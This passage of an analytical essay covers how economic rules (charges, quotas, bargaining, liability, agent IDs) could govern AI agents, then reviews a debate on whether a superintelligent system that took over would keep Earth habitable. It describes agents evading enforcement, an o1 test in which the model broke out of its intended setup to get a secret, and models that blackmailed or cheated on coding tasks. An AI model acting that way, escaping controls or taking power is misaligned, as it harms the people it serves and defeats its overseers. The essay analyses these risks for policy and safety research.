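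A charge also restrains only those who count money as a cost. An agent told to finish a job by morning, with no instruction to economise, may pay whatever a shared cluster charges until its budget runs out. The charge then limits spending through the operator, who sees the bill and sets a smaller budget next time.

A quota avoids that problem by limiting m directly. It can also work better when conditions change without the regulator noticing. Suppose a new crop raises the value of water to the farm from 12 to 18 per unit. The best dam is now m = 3, for a combined gain of 27 across everyone affected. Under the old charge of 8, the farm builds to m = 5 and the combined gain is only 15, while the old quota of 2 gives 24.

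Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, under this kind of uncertainty, quotas work better than charges when harm rises steeply with use, and charges work better when it rises slowly. AI agents may find new uses for a resource faster than regulators can revise its price. That favours quotas for the last of a river's flow, where taking slightly too much does great damage. A price is probably enough for idle processors.

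### Bargaining over the stream

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a tax may be unnecessary. If the law clearly assigns rights and bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will agree on the best outcome whoever holds the rights.

If the people downstream have a right to the water, the farm must buy their permission to build a dam. A dam of m = 2 is worth 20 to the farm and costs the people downstream 8, so the price will be between 8 and 20. If the farm has the right to dam the stream, the people downstream must pay it to build less. Cutting the dam from 6 to 2 costs the farm 16 and saves the people downstream 64, so the price will be between 16 and 64. The dam is the same size in both cases, but in the second the people downstream end up at least 24 worse off than with no dam.

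Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. Suppose a hundred households live downstream. Paying the farm to cut its dam creates a gain of 64 − 16 = 48, or 0.48 per household. If meetings and paperwork cost each household 0.5, the deal isn't worth making. Even if bargaining is free, each household does best when the other 99 pay. If the households hold the right instead, and the farm needs every signature, the last household to sign can demand most of the gain.

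Lack of money is another obstacle, but it need not rule out a deal. Households that can raise only 4 could in principle pay the farm to stop at m = 4, which would cut their loss from 72 to 32. So small a payment could be enough because the farm gains little from the last units of its dam. But if the farm knows how much the households would save, it may demand more. It could also threaten to build to m = 8, which would leave it only 4 worse off than its preferred dam but add 56 to the households' loss. A planning agent that expects payment for restraint has a reason to make such threats.

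None of this helps people who don't know what lowered the stream, because they have nobody to bargain with.

### Paying afterwards

Under liability, the farm can build as much as it chooses without a prior deal, and then pays for the damage. If it always has to pay in full, it builds to m = 2 and keeps 12, and the people downstream lose nothing overall.

If they can prove their case only half the time, the farm expects to pay m² and builds to m = 3. The farm's k is then the chance that it has to pay. Courts can make up for the unproven cases by awarding more than the damage when a claim succeeds, if the defendant has the money.

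Defendants often can't pay for all the damage they cause. Suppose a court can take at most 20 from the farm. If the farm builds to m = 2 and pays for all the damage, it keeps 12. If it builds to m = 6 and loses the 20, it keeps 36 − 20 = 16, so it builds to 6, and the people downstream bear 52 of their loss of 72. Liability has no effect on the dam unless the court can take at least 24. Above that point, the farm builds only to 2.

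Economists call a defendant who cannot pay damages "judgment-proof". A software agent that owns nothing and answers to a company with almost no money is close to the extreme case. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as with cars. It works best when the insurer can see what the customer is doing and raise the premium for greater risks, such as a bigger dam.

### Who answers for an agent?

Hadfield and Koh consider two ways of giving the injured party someone to sue. The first is to register every AI agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. They point out that this goes further than most existing law, which seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control. Employers and other principals are usually liable only for what their agents do within the authority they were given. That limit is hard to apply to an AI agent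 whose only instruction is to make a million dollars.

The second way is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, which can sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would need assets that a court could seize. Unless the law also required it to hold enough, operators could assign risky work to agents with few assets, and the farm's calculation with a limit of 20 would apply to each one.

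Both approaches depend on knowing which agent did what. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose systems outside the agent to establish this. They compare the usual work on making agents behave well to driver training, and their proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras.

One proposal, identity binding, links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when somebody has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. An agent ID would identify each running copy of an agent, and could link any helpers it starts to the original. Internet addresses don't do this reliably, because they change and several users may share one.

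Chan and colleagues also suggest agent channels, which are separate entrances to a website for automated visitors. An overloaded site could close the agent channel and stay open to people. With IDs and a separate channel, Wikimedia might have learned within hours whose agents were flooding its query service.

People can get around every one of these measures. They can strip identifying data from a message, steal an ID or send an agent through the human entrance. Chan and colleagues think a separate entrance will attract agents only if it is faster or has looser limits, and that there is little time to build one because agents are getting better at using pages made for people. Certificates of good behaviour can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that websites certified by the privacy company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. Binding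 agents to names also reduces anonymity, which whistleblowers and other people at risk may need.

The last proposals from Chan and colleagues concern redress. Reporting systems would collect complaints, including those from other agents, and rollbacks would reverse an agent's actions where possible. Railway's recovery of PocketOS's database resembled a rollback, although it couldn't make up for the day the rental businesses had lost. Easy rollbacks may also make operators careless, since someone else undoes their mistakes. In that case, a rollback reduces the harm from each accident but also lowers k. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting rollbacks to users who pay an insurance premium or part of each claim.

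### Charges on crawlers

The web is an obvious place to try a Pigouvian charge, because visitors normally pay nothing for requests that cost the site money to answer. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets site owners charge automated visitors. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an application of Pigou's idea.

The resemblance is only partial, because site owners choose the price and have no reason to limit it to the cost of the harm. Suppose crawlers could make a million requests to a site, with values to them spread evenly between 0 and 1 cent, and each request costs the site 0.2 cents. A charge of 0.2 cents would remove the requests worth less than they cost and leave 800,000. But the owner earns most by charging 0.6 cents, which leaves only 400,000. The lost requests may include those of a small search engine or a university.

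A bigger weakness is that the charge applies only to visitors who identify themselves as machines. Shahidi and colleagues note that capable agents can imitate human browsing or run on the user's own computer. Their account of pay-per-crawl explains the incentive but gives no results, as it was published only about ten weeks after the launch. Wikimedia's paid service has moved some costs back to the companies that buy it, but in October 2026 the foundation was still covering the cost of traffic from OpenAI's agents. Raising the price would bring in more from the companies that pay, but it would also give everyone else a stronger reason to disguise their agents.

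### Charges on data centres

Electricity companies are in a better position, because a data centre can't pose as a household. In the earlier example, other customers paid $20 million of the $80 million annual cost of a data centre's new equipment. A separate tariff could charge the data centre the full $80 million, or 16 cents per kilowatt-hour on top of 5 cents for fuel, while everyone else would still pay 15 cents.

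Even then, if the data centre uses only half the electricity it planned to, it contributes $40 million and the others must pay the rest. A contract that makes it pay for at least 85 per cent of the planned amount guarantees $68 million and cuts the possible shortfall to $12 million.

Ohio's regulator approved a rule of this kind in July 2025 for customers of the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The utility later reported that requests for connection had fallen from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. This suggests that the rule discouraged many applicants who had been reserving capacity they weren't prepared to pay for.

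The fall in requests doesn't show that household bills are lower than they would have been. Ohio also belongs to PJM, the regional grid where demand from data centres pushed up auction prices. A local tariff can stop neighbours from paying for unused power lines, but it doesn't address those higher auction prices.

### Letting agents do the bargaining

If bargaining often fails because it takes too much effort, AI agents might make it more workable. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could make it much easier to find partners, negotiate and check that people keep their promises. Because an agent's time is worth little, it could start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead.

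If agents cut each household's cost of taking part from 0.5 to 0.01, the hundred households would have 47 of the 48 left to share. Lowering that cost doesn't stop a household from letting the others pay, but an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people join, can. Chan and colleagues list such contracts among the commitments that agents could make for their users. If each household pledges 0.2, to be paid only if all hundred pledge, the total of 20 covers the farm's cost of 16, and a household that refuses ends the deal for everyone, including itself.

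But agents can bargain well only if they know what people want. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be easy for someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, and harder for a buyer, who may not be able to list everything that matters to her. People who live along a stream are more like the buyer. An agent might sell their water cheaply because nobody told it that their children swim in the stream. If a platform supplies the agent, the agent may also steer users towards deals that suit the platform.

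Negotiating skill also affects the price. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early research in which more capable assistants won better deals for their users. If the farm holds the right and the price can be anywhere from 16 to 64, a farm with the better negotiator might get 60. The dam would be the right size, but the households would be only 4 better off than if the farm had built to m = 6.

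Agents can also make bargaining worse. Easily written job applications have already overwhelmed employers, as easily written letters have overwhelmed courts, and easily made offers could do the same to anyone who owns a well. Anonymous agents could also hide who is buying. Shahidi and colleagues recall that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers couldn't raise their prices. They count this among the benefits of anonymity, though the benefit goes to the buyer. Farmers selling water rights one at a time to an agent they can't identify might not realise until the last sale that together they had sold the rights to the whole river.

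### Markets walled off from people

Tomašev and colleagues ask whether agents should trade in their own markets. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents deal with one another, and call it permeable if events inside it can easily affect the human economy. They expect a large, permeable one to arise by accident unless people design something else. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning, when automated trading apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

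One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. This could slow the spread of a financial panic, but it would do less to protect shared resources, because agents paid in the separate currency would still use the same electricity as everyone else. The controls would protect other users only if they also limited how much power, water or network capacity agents could buy from outside, which would make them work as a quota.

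A separate currency could also deal with unequal wealth. Building on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of it and letting their agents bid for resources such as computing power. By Dworkin's test, the result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If two users want the same holiday flat, the agent of the user who cares less could give it up in return for payment, then spend that on something its user cares about more.

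Equal budgets would help people who need a resource as much as their neighbours but have less money. But they wouldn't make agents equally good at bidding, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that people without agents would need some other way to take part. It would also be hard for one company or country to keep a market sealed. Each participant gains by trading across the boundary, so keeping the market sealed is itself a commons problem. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the law might have to forbid dealings with unregistered agents.

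### What evasion is worth

The stream example shows how much an agent gains by escaping each of these arrangements and building to m = 6 anyway.

| Arrangement, with m = 2 if the farm complies | Farm's gain if it complies | People downstream | Extra gain from evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 8 per unit | 4 | −8, unless they get a share of the money | 32 |
| Quota of 2 | 20 | −8 | 16 |
| Full liability | 12 | 0 | 24 |
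| Farm buys permission for 8 to 20 | 0 to 12 | 0 to +12 | 24 to 36 |
| Farm accepts 16 to 64 to build less | 36 to 84 | −24 to −72 | 16, if it keeps the payment |

An agent with k = 0 will evade a rule whenever evasion costs it less than the figure in the last column. The arrangements that are best for people downstream also tend to give the farm more reason to evade the rules, so they need better enforcement, even though all five lead to the same dam.

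Prices, liability and property rights may be harder to enforce against a software agent than against a farmer who dams a stream, since the farmer can't easily hide the dam and can face severe penalties. An agent may be able to change its name, move to servers in another country or split its work into pieces too small for anyone to notice. Its operator is usually easier to find, so these instruments can work through that person or company as long as the operator controls the agent and has something to lose. They stop working if the operator is beyond legal reach or the agent no longer obeys an operator.

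Developers can try to make agents unwilling, as well as unable, to evade the law. But Pigouvian taxes, Coasean bargaining over property rights, and legal liability were supposed to make good motives unnecessary. If enforcement depends on the agent's respect for rules, it relies on some of the regard for others that these policies were meant to replace.

### Rights for AI systems

A fine doesn't deter an agent that has nothing to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and which can reason strategically and have at least moderate power. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owners can switch it off or retrain it, and would want to if they could replace it with one that served them better. The system therefore already expects to be switched off or retrained, so threatening to punish it adds little. Salib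 and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

They start with a game in which people and AI systems each decide whether to attack.

| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People don't attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

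Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and each ends up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would be a fragile solution. People would in effect be giving a peaceful AI part of the 5,000 they could get by exploiting it. The AI needs more than 1,000 to stay peaceful, and people must keep more than 3,000, so a transfer of 1,500 works. If exploitation is worth only 3,999, no transfer meets both conditions. The AI also has reason to doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it later.

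Trade makes both sides richer. In a second game, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale and 1 from no sale. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so sensible people don't trade. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides prefer to be honest. An AI that can make such contracts and keep what it earns loses all its future deals if it destroys its customers.

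In a simplified calculation that combines the two games, each side expects to gain V from future trade. Lasting peace is then worth 3,000 + V and a surprise attack is worth 5,000, so peace is better if V is above 2,000. If both games use the same units, about 1,000 honest sales would be enough, since each adds 2.

But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. In this version, trade gives each side a reason to keep the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but trade doesn't create that expectation. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful and argue that cooperation can become the dominant strategy, though they accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen. A treaty can't solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

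The main objection is that V may not stay high. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument assumes people have something valuable to offer, and they rely partly on comparative advantage to support that assumption. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the trade will be worth much. If V falls to 500, attack becomes the better choice again, unless people can defend themselves well enough to bring the value of attacking them below 3,500. Stronger defences can therefore make up for having less to offer, and vice versa, but people who lose both have no protection in this model. Salib and Goldstein compare the relationship to that between a predator and the small cleaner fish that feed safely inside its mouth, but the predator has a reason to spare the fish only while it needs cleaning.

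For smaller harms, the best argument for the proposal is that if an AI owns property, a court can take it. An AI with 24 or more in its account would build the smaller dam, for the same reason the farm would. But the AI could also use its property to bid for land and electricity. And a contract protects only the people who sign it, so if an AI buys a reservoir from a willing owner, the families who used to draw water from it need rights of their own.

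Courts would also have to decide what counts as one AI, a question Salib discusses in an interview about the proposal on the AXRP podcast (episode 44, 2025). Because software can copy itself, an AI that owes damages might start a copy with the same goals and no debts, and leave no money in its own account for the court to collect. To prevent this, every copy would have to inherit the agent's ID and the debts attached to it.

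## Would a far more powerful system leave people a habitable Earth?

Courts, taxes and trade protect people only if people can make an AI system comply or can offer it something useful to its goals. They might be able to do neither with a system far more capable than humanity, which nobody has built yet. The dispute over what such a system would do with Earth depends partly on physics, where the numbers are fairly well established, and partly on what goals the system would have, which everyone is guessing at.

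### Living things as fuel

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper that describes the Bit Universe, has argued that a powerful enough system would kill everyone if it were truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life.

One of his reasons is that living things contain energy. Working from memory, he says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. A rough check suggests this is about right for land. All living things together hold something like 2 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to Earth's land in eight days. But Earth as a whole absorbs that much sunlight in less than two days, so the biosphere would be a very small fuel supply in the long run.

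Soares replies that an indifferent system can use both the biosphere and the Sun, so the biosphere is worth using if it yields more energy than it takes to collect, like the "cheap lunch" in his earlier paper. Extra energy is also worth most at the start, because it speeds up everything the system builds afterwards.

Soares also points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than guarding against a rival. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answers that a very powerful system could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the threat of a rival might give a fairly weak system a reason to kill people, but would give a very strong one little reason to do so.

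### A little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, argued in 2024 that a superintelligence might not spare Earth even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. He was answering optimists who say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. He imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to $77, the same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, who won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

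The fraction is easy to check. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius R, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance d from the Sun:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

With R at 6,370 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Readers objected that Arnault has given a lot to charity, around $100 million by one estimate. In his essay, Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault has done some good. He uses the comparison only to show that wealth doesn't make anyone pay for a goal they don't have. He adds that the size of the solar system wouldn't matter to a system that did want people alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

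The argument assumes that the system always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies will keep building more driven systems as long as those systems are more profitable. He also thinks that a goal with a hundred parts will probably include one that a little more energy would always help achieve. As an early sign of this drive, he cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the secret text.

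That shows persistence, but the task ended once the model had the text. Another reader offered the counterexample of a program that plays the board game Hex and was trained only to win. Once its win is secure, it takes longer than necessary to finish, and its makers had trouble training it to finish quickly. A system with a goal it can fully achieve might likewise leave a lot of sunlight unused, but it would have no reason to leave the sunlight that people need.

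### How much heat Earth can take

A Dyson sphere would take a long time to build. Christiano finds it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate first, as a by-product.

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Seen from space, it radiates like an object at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, although greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer. If machines add heat equal to a share x of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the planet warms by about

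255 × ((1 + x)^(1/4) − 1) degrees

before it loses heat as fast as it gains it. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. The last column of the table is an invented case in which an automated industry starts from today's level and doubles every year.

| Heat released (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years away at 1% growth | Years away if it doubles yearly |
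|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | Now | Now |
| 1,200 | 1% | 0.6 °C | About 410 | 6 |
| 12,000 | 10% | 6 °C | About 640 | 9 |
| 120,000 | 100% | 48 °C | About 870 | Under 13 |

Feedbacks would make this worse. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so the warming in the second row would probably be two or three times as large. The formula badly understates the warming in the last row, because a planet that hot would eventually lose its oceans.

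Published estimates are similar. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) models the loss of liquid water and other effects of growing energy use. According to Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*, Balbi and Lingam found that growth of 1 per cent a year would make the planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that at the faster growth of recent centuries, the surface would reach water's boiling point in just over 400 years. He told UC San Diego that the calculation shows such growth can't last and is not a prediction. ScienceAlert quotes Balbi and Lingam as saying that waste heat has little effect on the climate today.

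Continued industrial growth on Earth's surface would eventually make the planet uninhabitable even if nobody meant any harm, and an industry run by machines could reach that point in years instead of centuries.

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take light from crops and forests. Even if panels covered all the land and sea and turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would supply less than 20,000 terawatts. An industry that needed more power would have to use something like nuclear fusion, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down, and both add new heat to Earth.

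### What would move industry into space?

Heat would eventually harm the system's own machines, much as silt harmed the farm that built the dam, so even an indifferent system would have a reason to limit the heat at some point. But processors can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so the system might act far too late for people.

Space also offers far more sunlight, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as Earth receives. Getting there needn't take much energy. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity requires at least 63 million joules, which a square metre of ordinary solar panel in space would produce in under three days. Rockets waste a lot of energy, but the bigger obstacle is the time needed to build factories and launchers, and the system would have to build the first ones on Earth.

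An indifferent system would also have no reason to close its factories on Earth while they still added to its output, even if it had others in space. Earth's industry would stay below, say, 1,000 terawatts only if somebody could enforce a limit or the system's objective included some regard for the people who live there.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that a Dyson sphere could overheat Earth even if it left a gap for sunlight. If the collectors orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does and give off their waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth receives normal sunlight through the gap and about as much energy again in infrared. That puts it at least in the last row of the table. Without the gap, Earth would get only the infrared, so it might stay warm, but it would be dark and crops would fail. To spare people, the system would have to leave the gap and also direct its waste heat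 away from Earth.

### The price of sparing people

Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accept much of this. Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if a system had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But both think it quite possible that the system would care slightly about people, which might be enough because sparing them would take so few of its resources.

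In their view, the main downside for the system is delay, because keeping Earth liveable would slow its early growth. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Even a patient system would lose something by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. He puts the total loss at well below a billionth of what the system could eventually obtain.

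How much a delay matters depends on the system's situation, as some invented cases show:

| Why the system loses by waiting | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| One ten-billionth of what it could reach slips away each year | About 8 parts in a trillion |
| It discounts the future at 3% a year | About 0.25% |
| It discounts the future at 10% a year | About 0.8% |
| It is racing a rival, and both double in size every year | It ends up 5.6% smaller than it would have been |

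A system that cares weakly about people still sacrifices them if it gains more elsewhere than they are worth to it (Theorem 3). Almost any regard for people would outweigh the gain in the top row, but the regard would have to be nearly seven billion times as strong in the bottom row. Greenblatt names impatience and races as cases in which slight regard would fail to protect people. A race is also a commons problem, because two rivals that both waited a month would keep their relative positions, but one that waited alone would fall behind.

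Yudkowsky's fraction is therefore a poor measure of what a system would give up by leaving people a habitable Earth. For a patient system that will spread to other stars, a tiny fraction of one star's light is far too little to matter. For a system in a hurry, the sunlight is still a minor loss, but the delay may not be.

A system that cared only slightly about people would also do little to protect them while it was taking power. If killing most of them made victory more certain, then by sparing them the system could lose everything it hoped to gain. A less powerful system is more likely to be in that position.

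### A small weight or a small share?

Christiano cites human preferences as evidence that an AI system could plausibly care slightly about people. He argues that humanity would willingly spend more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on many things, such as helping aliens or avoiding the deaths of strangers. People have some kindness toward powerless creatures even though evolution didn't select for it. Human preferences are a messy mixture, and Christiano expects an AI system's to be messy too, so kindness could arise in many ways.

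In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objected that a system that cares slightly about people wouldn't therefore set aside a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. If saving Earth requires the system to give up a galaxy, it will save Earth only if it prefers Earth to a galaxy, however many other galaxies it has.

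Greenblatt replied that he means something stronger than a faint preference. He means a system willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has, as people do when they give up something trivial to leave others alone. This kind of regard is coherent, and some people have it, but his reply assumes part of what he needs to show. In the Bit Universe, the agent cared about the human region at every w above zero and still burned the human 1s whenever w was below ½.

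Soares has a different doubt, suspecting that a system with some interest in people would find something it liked better than the people who happen to exist, such as an improved imitation of them. He thinks humans are similar, and expects that if they met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. Christiano answers that ordinary helpers notice when the creatures they are helping hate the help, and try something else. He seems right about most human helpers, at least in obvious cases. The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that a misaligned system might keep people and change them instead of killing them. But people have also driven many species to extinction despite caring a little about animals.

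A system that cares about people might still not preserve the Earth. Greenblatt notes that a system that cares very little about people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the scans on computers. He estimates that the scans might take a trillionth of the system's resources or less. Keeping Earth intact would use more, though probably still under a billionth.

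### Keeping people for somebody else

A system with no regard for people might still keep them alive because someone else values them. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or suspect that it is in a simulation built to test how it treats its makers. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether the system wouldn't put the chance of such a test above 4.5 in 10 billion, which is roughly the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. If failing the test meant losing everything, a chance above that would justify leaving Earth its sunlight.

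A familiar weakness of this reasoning is that an imagined judge could want anything. The system would have to think that more of the possible judges, or more powerful ones, would reward it for sparing people than for doing something else with Earth. Soares adds that people would then owe their survival to kind aliens, and that the system could scan everyone's brain before destroying the bodies and sell the scans later. Scans take few resources to store and keep the system's options open, so uncertainty about buyers gives it more reason to keep records of people than to keep Earth habitable.

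### Does training produce indifferent systems?

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't predict what goals will form inside a system they train, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream. They argue that the system, once powerful, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

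Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute that training works this way. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, whose work critics say will destroy the world. They point out that evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will predictably grow up to condemn it too.

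They also reject the book's examples of "alien drives", such as models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. They say that humans do all these things and that most models rarely do. They ask what evidence could count against the theory if the kindness of today's models is dismissed because a hostile system could fake it. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign.

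Their point about evolution weakens the ice-cream analogy. The results from SEAM, the test with the pregnant client and the hot tub, also suggest that training can instil some regard for others. But the results varied greatly between models, and none of the models had the power to ignore people altogether. A system also doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous. One reader replied that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be a disaster too.

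The criticism that the theory can't be tested applies to the book's claim about what training produces, but not to the argument about indifference, which covers only what would follow if a system had full power and no regard for people.

Barnett and colleagues also expect developers to have time to correct mistakes. They see a long middle stage between a harmless program and one that could defeat humanity. They would place a company like Microsoft in that stage, since nobody can easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever developers learn in that stage has to work the first time on a system that could defeat humanity. The two sides disagree about whether people will ever face such a system with the wrong goals, but if people did, they would have no further chance to correct it.

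### What each side has to assume

| Expectation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A system with full power makes Earth uninhabitable | It has a use for more energy or speed, and it values people at less than the price of sparing them |
| Slight regard saves people | The regard is for people as they are, the system can afford to wait, and it can take power without mass killing |
| The system keeps people for somebody else | It expects a buyer or judge who wants living people more than records of them |
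| Training prevents the problem | Regard for people survives as systems gain power, or developers catch its absence in time |

Assuming that a misaligned system takes over, Greenblatt first guessed that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He later became more pessimistic about industrial growth and raised the chance that it would kill most people from about 25 to 35 per cent. He also estimated a 35 per cent chance that the system would itself care enough about keeping people alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on it. A reader of his notes put that chance at about 1 per cent, and nobody has data that could settle the disagreement.

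Christiano says he would care about the risk roughly as much whether the chance of billions of deaths was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, because all three are unacceptable. He and Soares agree that human survival wouldn't make a takeover acceptable. Even if everyone lived, people would no longer control their future, and Earth would stay habitable only as long as the system had a reason to keep it that way.
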